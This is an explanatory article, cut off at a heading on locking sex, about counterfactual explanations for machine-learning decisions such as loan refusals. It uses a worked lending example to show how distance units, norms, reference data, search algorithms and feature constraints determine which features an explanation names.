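# How the choice of method shapes counterfactual explanations, and how far they can be trusted

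## What is a counterfactual explanation, and why can one decision have several?

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have had to differ for a computer model to reach another decision about them. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use models trained on past cases to make or support such decisions, and many of these models are too complicated for the people they affect to understand. A counterfactual explanation describes only what would have changed the result, not how the model works. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000 and explains that they would have been given the loan if their income had been £45,000.

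The idea has roots in philosophy, where David Lewis analysed "if things had been otherwise" statements in the 1970s by asking what holds in the nearest possible world. Papers disagree about who first applied it to machine decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) credits Wachter and colleagues. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) points to an earlier method by Martens and Provost, which looked for the words whose removal would change how a model classified a document.

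### A refused loan

Suppose a lender gives each applicant 0.05 points for every thousand of annual income, 0.2 for every year employed, and 0.6 for being male, and approves anyone who reaches 3. A model like this, which sorts people into classes, is called a classifier. Its features are income, years employed and sex, and its decision boundary is the line between refusal and approval, here a score of exactly 3. With no years employed, a woman reaches the boundary at an income of 60 thousand and a man at 48 thousand.

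A woman applies with an income of 40 thousand and 2 years of employment. She scores 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4, and the lender refuses her. Any one of three changes would have brought her score to the boundary.

| Change | New score | Feature named |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by 12 thousand, to 52 | 2.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 3 | Income |
| 3 more years employed, 5 in all | 2.0 + 1.0 + 0 = 3 | Years employed |
| Male instead of female | 2.0 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 3 | Sex |

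All three statements are true of this model, but she could learn only from the last one that the lender would have approved a man with her record.

The table does not list every possible change. A raise of 4 thousand together with two more years in work also adds 0.6, as do many other combinations, and a raise of 50 thousand would take her well past the boundary. The applicant is one point and the boundary is long, so she can cross it in many places. Models of real lending also allow several explanations for one decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues list three separate explanations for one credit denial, one naming the size of the loan, another the applicant's income and another the credit score.

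A recipient can therefore infer less from a counterfactual explanation than it might seem. If changing someone's race or sex flips the decision, the decision depended on race or sex. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a decision may depend on these attributes even when the counterfactual leaves them unchanged, as happened in their own experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, using data known to produce models biased against Black students. They then computed what changes would have given each of five students an average prediction. The counterfactuals for the two Black students changed their exam scores and made them white, while those for the three white students changed only their exam scores, although the same race-dependent model had produced every prediction.

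Feature-importance scores, the main rival form of explanation, would have put sex on the list, because they give every feature a number for its contribution to the model's output. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single prediction. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), averages how much the expected output changes as each feature becomes known. For a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the gap between the person's value and the average. If the average applicant earns 50 thousand and has worked 4 years, and half of applicants are men, the refused woman's scores are −0.5 for income, −0.4 for years employed and −0.3 for sex. These scores describe the model, but they don't show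 what would have got her the loan. If the average income were 40 thousand, her income would score zero, yet a raise of 12 thousand would still get her approved. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct two decision rules with identical SHAP scores, where overturning the decision requires changing two features under one rule but only one of the two, whichever it is, under the other. On real data, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues found in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) that the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's decision.

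### The 2017 objective

To find a counterfactual by computer, Wachter and colleagues reversed the usual procedure for training a model. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs match the known answers. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the person's data. It looks for the altered data x′ that solve

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

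Here x is the applicant's actual data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output she wants, in this case a score of 3. The squared difference is a penalty for missing that score. With her data unchanged, it equals (2.4 − 3)² = 0.36, and it falls to zero when the score reaches 3. It rises again if the score overshoots, which discourages needlessly large changes. The second term, d(x, x′), measures how far the altered data are from her actual data, so every change adds a penalty.

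The multiplier λ sets how much weight the formula gives to reaching the target outcome relative to keeping the data close to the original. If λ is small, leaving the data unchanged gives a lower total than changing them to reach the target. If λ can grow without limit, so does the penalty for any miss, and only data that hit the target remain candidates. The formula is then equivalent to finding the nearest x′ for which f(x′) = y′. A computer can't take λ to infinity, so the search raises it in steps and solves the problem again each time until the outcome is close enough to the target.

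For example, suppose only income can change, and a raise of 12 thousand counts as a distance of 1. With λ at 10, the best solution is a raise of about 10.3 thousand, which gives a score of 2.92. With λ at 100, it is a raise of about 11.8 thousand, which gives a score of 2.99. Both scores are below the threshold, so the lender would still refuse the applicant. Whoever runs the search therefore has to aim for a score slightly above the threshold or test the answer on the model before handing it over.

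Two parts of this procedure help explain why one decision can have several explanations. The first is the search, which can stop at a solution that is better only than those close to it. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it repeatedly from random starting values and keep the best result, and they add that the other solutions can serve as alternative explanations. The second part, the distance d, matters more. All three changes in the table bring the penalty to zero, so d alone ranks them. Someone has to choose how many thousands of income should count as equal to a year of work, let alone to a change of sex, because no fact about the applicant settles it.

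### Four ways to judge a counterfactual

Later researchers added requirements beyond the outcome and the distance. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering 14 counterfactual methods and 18 data sets, scores explanations on four main properties.

A counterfactual is *valid* if its changes flip the model's decision. A raise of 12 thousand is valid for the refused applicant, but a raise of 11 thousand is not, because it takes her only to 2.95. Validity depends on the model, so the raise of 12 thousand may not flip the decision at another bank.

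*Proximity* is how close the changed data is to the original, under a chosen distance measure. For numerical features, Furman and colleagues use straight-line distance. When some features are categorical, such as sex or contract type, they combine this distance with a count of the categorical features that differ.

*Sparsity* is higher when an explanation changes fewer features. The usual argument for it is that people find short explanations easier to understand. Some researchers treat sparsity as a special case of proximity, since the number of changed features is a kind of distance, but the sparsest explanation can be very different from the closest one. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a 25-year-old who earns €25,000. One valid counterfactual adds €40,000 to income and ten years to age.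 Another changes only age, adding 45 years. The second is sparser, but the first is closer once both features are on a common scale.

*Plausibility* is the degree to which the changed data resemble the data of real people. Furman and colleagues estimate it with a second model, which learns how common each combination of features is. For example, a woman with an income of 20 thousand and no years employed scores 1. Ten years in work at the same pay would get her approved. That change is valid and as sparse as possible, but the lender's records may contain hardly anyone with that income after ten years in work. Verma and colleagues illustrate two routes across the decision boundary, a short one that ends where there are no data and a longer one that stays among real cases. A method that penalizes implausibility takes the longer route.

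In the running example, the three single changes are all valid and equally sparse. Plausibility is unlikely to separate them either, if the lender sees many men earning 40 thousand and many women earning 52 thousand. The model alone therefore does not determine a single counterfactual explanation for the applicant.

### Explanation and recourse

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their circumstances to get a better one next time. The refused applicant's three explanations are not equally useful for these purposes. She can work towards a raise of 12 thousand. She can hardly use the explanation that a man would have got the loan to improve her chances, but it is by far the best of the three if she wants to bring a complaint.

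*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to obtain the outcome they want from a fixed model, counting only changes the person could make. For example, someone can increase their income or gain a doctorate, but they can't lose a doctorate or change their age or sex. The paper's software either finds the easiest feasible action for a given person or proves that none exists. The 2017 method doesn't guarantee this, and may suggest changing a feature nobody can alter while missing a change the person could make.

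Even a counterfactual made up entirely of changeable features can mislead as advice. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) distinguish between asking what profile would have obtained the loan and asking what actions would have produced that profile. The objective above answers the first question, and it assumes that each feature can change without affecting the others. Suppose the lender counts years with the current employer, and the applicant gets her extra 12 thousand by changing jobs. Her income is now 52 thousand, but her years employed drop to zero, so she scores 2.6 and the lender refuses her again. If she changes jobs, she needs an income of 60 thousand. Predicting this requires a model of how her circumstances affect one another, which access to the classifier alone does not provide. Verma and colleagues thought in 2020 that the line between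 counterfactual explanations and recourse had blurred, because newer methods took feasibility into account, but a recent thesis, *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), still presents the two as separate formulations.

### Steering the explanation, and relying on it

If one refusal has many true explanations, it matters who chooses which one to give. The *provider* produces the explanation and is usually the organisation that built or uses the model. The *recipient* gets it and is typically the person the decision concerns. An *auditor* is an outsider who checks decisions or explanations, perhaps on that person's behalf. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that the importance of this choice depends on whether these parties want the same thing. A company that builds a tool for diagnosing skin cancer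 and the doctors who use it both gain from the most revealing explanation. A lender and a refused applicant have conflicting interests, since the applicant may use whatever she learns to challenge the lender.

This raises the problem of manipulability, which is how far the provider can steer which explanation the recipient sees. Without lying, the lender in the example can report the raise of 12 thousand and leave out the sentence about sex. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) distinguishes strategies that tamper with the model or its data to influence the explanations from strategies that exploit the explanation step directly. Choosing among true counterfactuals is a strategy of the second kind, and it doesn't change the lender's decisions.

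Robustness is a separate property. An explanation is robust if it stays valid, or stays similar, when something changes, so the term is of little use unless we specify what changes. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) sorts the research into four kinds.

- **Model changes.** The lender retrains its model or raises the threshold to 3.2, and the applicant who has brought her income up to 52 thousand still falls short.
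- **Model multiplicity.** The lender could have deployed another, equally accurate model, under which the same raise might not have sufficed.
- **Noisy execution.** She follows the advice imperfectly and gets a raise of 11 thousand.
- **Input changes.** A woman with nearly the same data asks for an explanation, and ought to receive a similar one.

Running the same method again for the same person can also produce an explanation with different features, because many methods search at random.

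The small worked example is fragile in most of these respects because a search for the smallest sufficient change ends on the boundary or barely past it. This leaves no margin if the model shifts or the raise is smaller than planned. The provider can add a margin by recommending a larger change. An income of 60 thousand would give the applicant a score of 3.4, enough to meet the higher threshold.

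That explanation would be more robust, but just as useful to a lender with something to hide, because it also names only income. Making an explanation robust doesn't stop a provider from choosing it selectively. Even a lender with nothing to hide, if it passes on the smallest change its software finds, can tell her to earn 12 thousand more and then refuse her when she comes back.

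## How do the algorithm and its settings decide which features are named?

The refused applicant is 0.6 points short, and she could have made up the difference by earning 12 thousand more, working three more years or being a man. Software that reports only one of these has to rank them. The ranking depends on the units it uses to measure each change, how it adds several changes together, which records it treats as realistic, and how it searches. None of these choices changes the lender's model. Many providers also forbid changes to certain features, but here the software may change all three unless stated otherwise.

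### Choosing the units

Income is measured in thousands, employment in years and sex in two categories, so they need a common scale before a distance can combine them. The usual approach divides each numerical change by some typical amount and counts any change of category as 1. Suppose the software divides income by 10 thousand and employment by 2 years. A raise of 12 thousand then has a distance of 1.2, 3 extra years of employment 1.5 and a change of sex 1.0, so the explanation names sex because that distance is the smallest. With different divisors, it could name income or employment instead.

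| Income unit | Employment unit | Raise of 12 thousand | 3 more years | Change of sex | Feature named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 2 years | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Sex |
| 15 thousand | 2 years | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Income |
| 10 thousand | 4 years | 1.2 | 0.75 | 1.0 | Years employed |

If the income unit is above 12 thousand, the explanation does not mention sex, and the applicant would have no way to see that the choice of unit had this effect.

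Wachter and colleagues suggest using each feature's median absolute deviation in the data as its unit. For income, this is the median of the gaps between each applicant's income and the median income. If five applicants earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 200 thousand, the median is 50, the gaps are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 150, and the median absolute deviation is 10. A feature that varies widely between people gets a large unit, so a given change in it counts for little.

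The standard deviation would be about 63 thousand for these five people, mostly because of the one high earner. If that person earned 70 thousand instead, it would drop to about 14 thousand, while the median absolute deviation would still be 10 thousand. Wachter and colleagues prefer the median absolute deviation partly because outliers affect it so little. That is a sensible statistical reason, but the choice affects our applicant. With employment still measured in units of 2 years, her explanation names sex under the median absolute deviation and income under either standard deviation.

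A third common unit is the range, the gap between the largest and smallest values in the data. The income range here is 170 thousand, so a raise of 12 thousand has a distance of only 0.07. A change of sex still counts as 1, the same as moving from the lowest income to the highest. Scaling by range therefore pushes explanations towards numerical features, however much weight the model gives to sex.

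Counting every change of category as 1 is also a makeshift solution. Dividing by the median absolute deviation doesn't work for sex, because the deviation is zero if more than half of the applicants are women. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, a widely used method that also counts every change of category as 1. They considered measures based on how common each category is, but objected that a new degree is hard to get no matter what share of people hold one. A similar objection could apply to income, because the median absolute deviation measures how much incomes differ between applicants, which indicates little about how hard it is for this applicant to get a raise. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan think users would ideally set their own weights for the features.

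The method in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019), usually called CFproto, estimates the distances between categories from the model's predictions or from the other features in the data. Two occupations that tend to get similar predictions then count as close together, so an explanation can suggest moving from one to the other as a small change.

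### Adding up several changes

If the applicant's sex is held fixed and the units are again 10 thousand and 2 years, the software still needs a rule for combining the two changes into one distance. Mathematicians call this rule a norm.

The simplest rule measures distance by adding up the absolute changes. Every further thousand of income then adds the same distance as the last, so the shortest route is to put the whole change into whichever feature gains the most points per unit of distance. One unit gains 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 points for income and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for employment, so the explanation names only a raise of 12 thousand.

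Adding the squares of the changes makes the first small change in a feature very cheap and each further one more expensive. If a is the raise in thousands and b the number of extra years, the software now has to solve

minimise (a/10)² + (b/2)²  subject to  0.05a + 0.2b = 0.6

The answer is a raise of about 7.3 thousand together with about 1.2 more years. Its sum of squares is 0.88, compared with 1.44 for the raise alone, so the explanation includes both features. In a weighted-sum model with no limits on the changes, minimizing the sum of squares changes every feature with a nonzero weight. If a lender's model had 30 such features, the explanation would include all 30.

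Wachter and colleagues saw both effects in their experiment with law students. The model predicted below-average first-year results for one white student with a grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. These are the changes that would have raised the prediction to average when the researchers restricted race to its two recorded values.

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
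| Squares, no scaling | 2.7 → 8.4 | 18.3 → 20.6 |
| Squares, scaled by standard deviation | 2.7 → 2.9 | 18.3 → 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by median absolute deviation | No change | 18.3 → 34.9 |

Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so without scaling, a change to an impossible average of 8.4 counted as small. Scaling moved most of the change to the exam, and switching from squared changes to absolute changes removed the grade average from the explanation. All three rows use the same student and model.

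Some methods combine the rules. Van Looveren and Klaise multiply the absolute changes by a setting called β and add the squared changes. In the loan example, with sex still fixed, the applicant hears about both her income and her years of employment if β is below 9.6, but only about her income if β is 9.6 or higher.

Schleich and Zhang (2021), in *GeCo*, combine the number of changed features, the sum of the absolute changes and the largest single change. They tested different weights for these on two data sets, one about credit-card defaults in Taiwan and one from the 1994 US census. When only the sum counted, their method changed 1.27 features on average in the credit data. When they gave half the weight to the number of features, it always changed one feature in both data sets. They warn that this single change may be larger than the several smaller ones it replaces.

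### Comparing with real applicants

A small change can still produce an unrealistic profile, so many methods use the lender's records to keep explanations plausible. Their explanations therefore depend on who is in those records.

Suppose the most similar approved applicant is a man with an income of 42 thousand and 3 years employed, who scores 3.3. Google's What-If Tool, an interactive program for inspecting models, would offer his record as the counterfactual. His record is certainly plausible, but it differs from the refused woman's in all three features, so all three appear in the explanation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) calls such a record the nearest unlike neighbour. It treats this record as the basic explanation and describes a method named NICE as an improvement on it. NICE copies values from the neighbour only until the decision changes.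 The woman would score 2.5 with his income and 2.6 with his years employed, but exactly 3 with his sex. That changes the decision, so sex is the only feature in the explanation.

If the man is removed from the records, the nearest approved applicant is a woman with an income of 50 thousand and 5 years employed, who scores 3.5. Copying her income gives a score of 2.9, which isn't enough, while copying her years employed gives 3, which is. The explanation now names years employed because someone else's record was removed.

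Less drastic choices can have the same effect. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) considers only neighbours whose outcome the model predicted correctly. If the lender's model approves people it expects to repay, and the man later defaulted, NICE would skip him and use the approved woman, while the What-If Tool would still use him. The units also matter. With units of 10 thousand and 2 years, the man's distance from the applicant is 1.7 and the woman's is 2.5. By default, NICE divides by each feature's range instead. With ranges of 170 thousand and 30 years, his distance is about 1.05 and hers is about 0.16, so she becomes the reference even if he stays in the data.

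CFproto instead uses the records to build a prototype. It has the model classify a sample of them, then summarises the approved people most similar to the applicant, either as an average of their records in compressed form or, in a simpler version, as one nearby record. A penalty for distance from the prototype draws the counterfactual towards it. Van Looveren and Klaise illustrate the purpose with a house valued below £500,000. Adding bedrooms on paper might push the model's valuation above that figure, but the house would still have the floor area of a cheaper one. Their method tends to change the floor area as well, even though this makes the explanation longer.

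The same thing happens to the applicant in a simplified version. We hold sex fixed, take the approved woman as the prototype, and add the squared distance from her to the sum of absolute changes, with equal weight. The best answer changes from a raise of 12 thousand to a raise of 5 thousand and two more years employed, which gives a score of 3.05. The explanation now includes years employed because the approved woman has more of them, and a larger penalty would move the answer even closer to her.

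As the loan example suggests, a provider that wants realistic counterfactuals will usually end up naming more features. Brughmans and colleagues ran ten methods on 40 data sets and ranked them for each explained case, with 1 as the best rank. For neural networks, the version of NICE built for short explanations had an average rank of 1.42 on sparsity and 4.07 on plausibility. The version that uses the neighbour's whole record averaged 5.17 on sparsity and 3.10 on plausibility. The researchers designed NICE, but this comparison is between two versions of it, so it doesn't favour their method over a rival's.

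Relying on records can also leave a person without any explanation. Schleich and Zhang looked at a 49-year-old woman in the census data for whom the model predicted an income below $50,000. The data contained nobody with a better prediction who satisfied the constraints on how she could change, so two methods that depended on finding such a person returned nothing.

### Searching for an answer

The units, norm and records define what counts as a good counterfactual, but the algorithm still has to find one. With dozens of features, it can't try every combination.

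Wachter and colleagues use gradient descent. The algorithm starts from random values, calculates how a slight change in each feature would affect the objective, moves every feature a little in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats. Because this search can miss the best answer, different starting values may lead to different features. Gradient descent also treats categories as numbers. In the law school experiment, it produced values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race, although only 0 and 1 were valid. The researchers then ran the search twice, with race fixed at each value in turn, and kept the closer result. For the loan applicant, the run with sex fixed at female would end with a raise at distance 1.2, and the run with sex fixed at male would end at distance 1.0, so the explanation would name sex.

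DiCE also uses gradient descent, but it looks for several counterfactuals at once. Its objective, which it tries to make as small as possible, is

average penalty for missing the decision + λ₁ · average distance − λ₂ · diversity

Mothilal and colleagues designed their penalty to be zero once a counterfactual is safely past the threshold. They found that when the penalty instead kept falling as the score rose, features such as income could reach their extreme values.

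The diversity term rewards counterfactuals for being far apart. For two counterfactuals at distance d, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², so an identical pair scores 0 and a pair at distance 1 scores 0.75. If the first explanation is that a man would have got the loan, pairing it with one that differs only slightly scores close to 0, while pairing it with one that names income scores much higher. The second explanation may therefore name income mainly because the first did not. In US bail data, DiCE gave one African-American woman four ways to have received a favourable prediction. One changed only her race, and another reduced the charge from a felony to a misdemeanour and her earlier offences from ten to nine.

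After the search, DiCE restores the original values of numerical features that changed only slightly, as long as the decision stays favourable. Suppose the search has suggested a raise of 12 thousand and one more year. The applicant would score 3.2, and would still score 3 without the extra year. If the year counts as a small enough change, DiCE drops it from the explanation. This clean-up step can therefore determine whether the explanation names a feature.

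Greedy methods, which don't use slopes, replace one feature at a time and always choose the replacement that looks best at that moment. SEDC, which Martens and Provost developed to explain how a model had classified a document, removed words in this way. Fernández-Loría and colleagues generalise it to other data by replacing a feature's value with a reference value, such as its average or most common category. Their version keeps a list of promising combinations, extends the best one first, and, once the decision changes, checks whether part of the combination would have been enough.

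Suppose the average applicant earns 50 thousand and has worked for 4 years. If most applicants are men, SEDC replaces sex with "male" and gets a score of 3, compared with 2.9 for average income and 2.8 for average employment, so it names sex. If most applicants are women, replacing sex with the most common category changes nothing. SEDC instead starts with income, adds employment, reaches 3.3 and reports that both were below average. A slight shift from a male to a female majority would therefore remove sex from the explanation, even though the decision is the same.

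NICE proceeds in a similar way but takes its values from the neighbour. In each round it tries every feature on which the applicant and the neighbour still differ, scores each replacement and keeps the best. The user chooses the scoring rule. One rule uses only the gain in the model's score, which favours short explanations. Another divides that gain by the added distance. A third multiplies it by the improvement in plausibility, measured with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses records and then reconstructs them, with larger errors on records unlike its training data.

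The greedy approach can include features the explanation doesn't need. Suppose the man is again the neighbour, the income unit is 15 thousand and NICE ranks features by gain per unit of distance. Copying his income gains the applicant 0.75 points per unit, copying his sex 0.6 and copying his years 0.4. NICE copies his income first, which takes her only to 2.5. It then copies his sex, which takes her to 3.1, and stops. Sex alone would have been enough, but the explanation also names income because the algorithm never undoes a step. SEDC's final check would have caught this.

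Genetic algorithms improve a large set of candidates over several rounds. *GeCo* describes one that favours short explanations. It would begin with copies of the refused applicant that each differ from her in one feature, with new values drawn from the lender's records. It ranks candidates that get the loan ahead of those that don't, and ranks the ones that get it by their distance from her. It keeps the best 100. In the next round it changes one more feature in each of these and also combines changes from different candidates. It stops when the five best candidates all get the loan and the latest round has added no new candidate to the five.

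GeCo takes new values from the records, so it can't suggest an income of 52 thousand unless a recorded applicant earns exactly that. If the next higher income in the data is 60 thousand, the raise becomes 20 thousand, and the explanation is less likely to name income. An analyst can also tell GeCo to treat related features as a group. If income and years employed form a group, GeCo can only use pairs of values that occur together in the data, so an explanation that names one will often name the other too.

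Even within this family, the starting point affects how many features change. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) describes an earlier genetic method, CERTIFAI, which starts with people on the favourable side of the boundary and brings them closer to the refused applicant. GeCo starts with the applicant and moves outwards. Schleich and Zhang built their own version of CERTIFAI, because the original implementation was not public, and found that it changed 3.15 features on average in the credit data, compared with 1.27 for GeCo. CERTIFAI changed more features because it had to remove differences that GeCo never introduced.

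The DiCE software package also offers a random search, which differs from the gradient method in the original paper. It draws random values for randomly chosen features and stops once it has as many valid counterfactuals as the user requested. If the user requests one, the search returns the first it finds, however far it is from the applicant. A simplified version might change one feature at a time, drawing incomes evenly from 30 to 200 thousand and years employed from 0 to 30. Most incomes and most numbers of years in those ranges would get her the loan, but only one of the two sexes would. The first valid answer would name income about 40% of the time, years employed slightly less often, and sex less than a quarter of the time. The search doesn't use distance, so the width of the ranges largely decides which feature is named. A second run may give a different answer.

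Speed often determines which of these methods is used. Gradient descent needs the slope of the model's output, but models made of many decision trees, which are popular for lending data, have no usable slope. Software can estimate slopes by querying the model repeatedly, but this is slow. In tests by Brughmans and colleagues, DiCE took more than two minutes per explanation for neural networks and over half an hour for tree-based models when it had no direct access to slopes. All versions of NICE averaged less than 2.1 seconds. A lender that has to explain thousands of refusals may choose NICE for its speed alone, and will then report whichever features NICE finds.

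### Exact answers

The methods described so far are heuristics, which usually find a good answer but, unlike exact methods, can't guarantee the best one. For simple weighted-sum models, integer programming finds the closest counterfactual that satisfies a given set of constraints. For some more complicated models, a method named MACE translates the model, the constraints and the distance into logical formulas, then uses a solver to check whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance. It repeats the check with different distances to narrow down the smallest one that works.

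In the case where NICE named both income and sex, an exact search over all possible values would have named only income. With income measured in units of 15 thousand, a raise of 12 thousand has a distance of 0.8, while NICE's answer has a distance of 1.13. NICE couldn't find this raise because it copies values from a neighbour, who earned only 42 thousand.

An exact method gives the provider no control over the search, which makes its answers easier to check. But the provider still chooses the units and norm that determine which counterfactual is closest. With an income unit of 10 thousand, the closest counterfactual changes the applicant's sex, and with a unit of 15 thousand it changes their income. If two counterfactuals are equally close, the result depends on a tie-breaking rule.

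Exact methods also have practical limits. In Schleich and Zhang's tests, MACE took about 30 minutes per explanation for tree-based models, and they had to switch to a single decision tree to compare it with GeCo. Even then, MACE's explanations were not the shortest. For the 49-year-old woman in the census data, GeCo changed only her capital gains, to $4,787, while MACE changed her capital gains to $4,826 and also changed a second feature, giving her capital losses of $20. MACE's solver stops within a small tolerance of the best distance, which may explain the second change, since $20 adds almost nothing to the total distance.

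Heuristics can miss the best answer by a wider margin. Schleich and Zhang tested GeCo on artificial models for which they knew the best answer. When changing one feature was enough, GeCo changed 1.7 on average, and when two were enough, it changed 2.9. Giving half the weight to the number of changed features fixed this.

Published comparisons don't settle which heuristic is best, because the results depend heavily on who runs the test. Schleich and Zhang report that GeCo always found an explanation. Brughmans and colleagues tested it against NICE on other data and report that it found one in fewer than half of the cases. Each team found that its own method performed better. We can therefore predict little about an algorithm's explanations from its name unless we also know its settings, data and constraints.

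### The model and the cost function

Whether the algorithm matters more than the rest of the set-up is partly an empirical question. Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) studied a related question in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*. Counterfactual methods look for a nearby input with a different output. So do methods for producing adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that trick a model into a mistake. A loan applicant doesn't want to trick the model, particularly if human experts make the final decision and may see that she is no more creditworthy than before. The researchers therefore asked how often a suggested change would convince the experts as well as the model.

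The researchers compared three recourse methods, including DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues, with three adversarial attacks on four data sets about law school, credit and criminal justice. In place of the experts, they used a second classifier that judged each person by the five most similar people in separate data reserved for this purpose. If this classifier rejected a change that had produced the desired result from the model, the researchers made the change 10% larger and tried again, up to five times.

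DiCE and one of the attacks usually did best, and the other attacks often beat Wachter's method. So whether a method was designed for explanations or for attacks made surprisingly little difference. According to the paper's summary, design choices such as the model and the cost function (the distance, with a weight for each feature) often matter more. The detailed results support this mainly for the model. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the simulated experts found the suggested changes less convincing, even though the model's accuracy fell by only 1.5 to 5%. Training the model to resist attacks tended to help, most clearly on the law school data. Changing the cost function had a small effect, and in one of the main tests the differences were not statistically significant.

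This is compatible with the loan example, where changing the unit for income was enough to replace one feature with another. Leemann and colleagues counted how often the simulated experts agreed with the new decision, and didn't compare which features each method had changed. If the experts would have approved the applicant both if she were a man and if she earned 12 thousand more, the two explanations would have counted as equally good.

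## What happens when some features are not allowed to change?

When the software in the loan example could change any feature, it sometimes changed the applicant's sex. Many providers prevent this by locking some features in advance so that the software can't change them. The locked features often include sex, race and age. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) locks all three in US census data and property type in data on New York homes, but adds that other choices would be reasonable. *FCx* (2026) gives the usual reason for locking race, which is that nobody can act on advice to change it.

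### Restricting the search

Without constraints, the search covers every profile that the model would approve. Each constraint removes some of these profiles. The common constraints on a feature j are shown below, where x is the applicant's data and x′ is the altered data.

| Constraint | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Locked feature | x′ⱼ = xⱼ | Sex stays female |
| One-way change | x′ⱼ ≥ xⱼ | Age can only rise |
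| Permitted range | low ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ high | Income stays below 50 thousand |
| Linked features | A rise in j also raises k | More years employed mean a higher age |

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MACE, handles locked features and features that can change in only one direction by adding formulas that the solver must satisfy. *ElliCE* (2026) limits a one-way feature to a range with one end at its current value. When it searches by gradient descent, it keeps locked features fixed and moves any value that leaves its range back inside.

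Linked features are harder to handle. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) gives the example of a bank customer whose account history grows by two years, which also makes the customer two years older. Simply holding age fixed ignores this link. Suppose the lender also deducted 0.05 points for each additional year of the applicant's age. Three more years of employment would add 0.6 points, but being three years older would subtract 0.15, so she would reach only 2.85. She would need four more years of employment, but software that holds her age fixed would report three.

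Tightening the constraints can never bring the nearest counterfactual closer, provided the search is exact. If B is the set of approved profiles under the tighter constraints and A the set under the looser ones, every profile in B is also in A, so

min over x′ in B of d(x, x′) ≥ min over x′ in A of d(x, x′)

In the loan example, with units of 10 thousand and 2 years and distances added up, each row below tightens the one above.

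| Constraints | Nearest counterfactual | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Male instead of female | 1.0 |
| Sex locked | Raise of 12 thousand | 1.2 |
| Sex locked, income at most 50 thousand | Raise of 10 thousand and half a year more employed | 1.25 |
| Sex and income locked | 3 more years employed | 1.5 |
| Sex and income locked, at most 4 years employed | None | – |

A heuristic can break this rule. In the earlier case, NICE copied the neighbour's income and then his sex, which produced a counterfactual at a distance of 1.13. If the provider had not allowed income to change, NICE would have copied only the neighbour's sex, and the distance would have been 1.

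Karimi and colleagues measured the effect of locking a feature on the 1994 US census data. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and used MACE to explain 500 unfavourable predictions. When the nearest counterfactual changed a person's age, they locked age and searched again.

| Distance measure | Share of counterfactuals that changed age | Average increase in distance after the lock |
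|---|---|---|
| Number of changed features | 13.2% | 9.0% |
| Sum of the changes | 20.4% | 100.3% |
| Largest single change | 84.4% | 32.8% |

The first row covers 66 people. For 27 of them, the new explanation changed only occupation or only capital gains, so by that measure it was exactly as close as the old one. However, the lock changed which feature they would have read about.

### When no explanation is left

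In the last row of the loan table, no change that the constraints allow would get the applicant the loan. An exact method, such as the one by Ustun and colleagues, can prove this.

A heuristic that returns no explanation may have missed one that exists. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals and colleagues ran several methods on one refused applicant from an Australian credit data set. GeCo found no explanation, but all the others did. *Prediction without Preclusion* warns that the output of existing methods may not be enough to establish whether a person has recourse.

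Ustun and colleagues found that ordinary modelling choices can leave people without recourse. They trained models to predict credit card default from the records of 30,000 people, and assumed that people could change only their spending, their payments and their education, which could only increase. A stronger penalty on the number of features barely affected accuracy, but it left some people with no way to get a favourable prediction. The researchers traced the problem to a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted, by comparing searches in which a feature was locked with searches in which it was free to change. They suggest replacing it with a feature that records only recent defaults, which people can eventually clear.

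Other software loosens the constraints when it finds no match. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026), on insurance pricing, adapts the What-If Tool's method and NICE so that they consider only records that match a customer's locked features. If no such record exists, the software accepts those that match on as many of the locked categories as possible. The customer would need to know about this fallback to interpret the result, because she may then differ from the person she is compared with on a locked feature.

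### Locking sex

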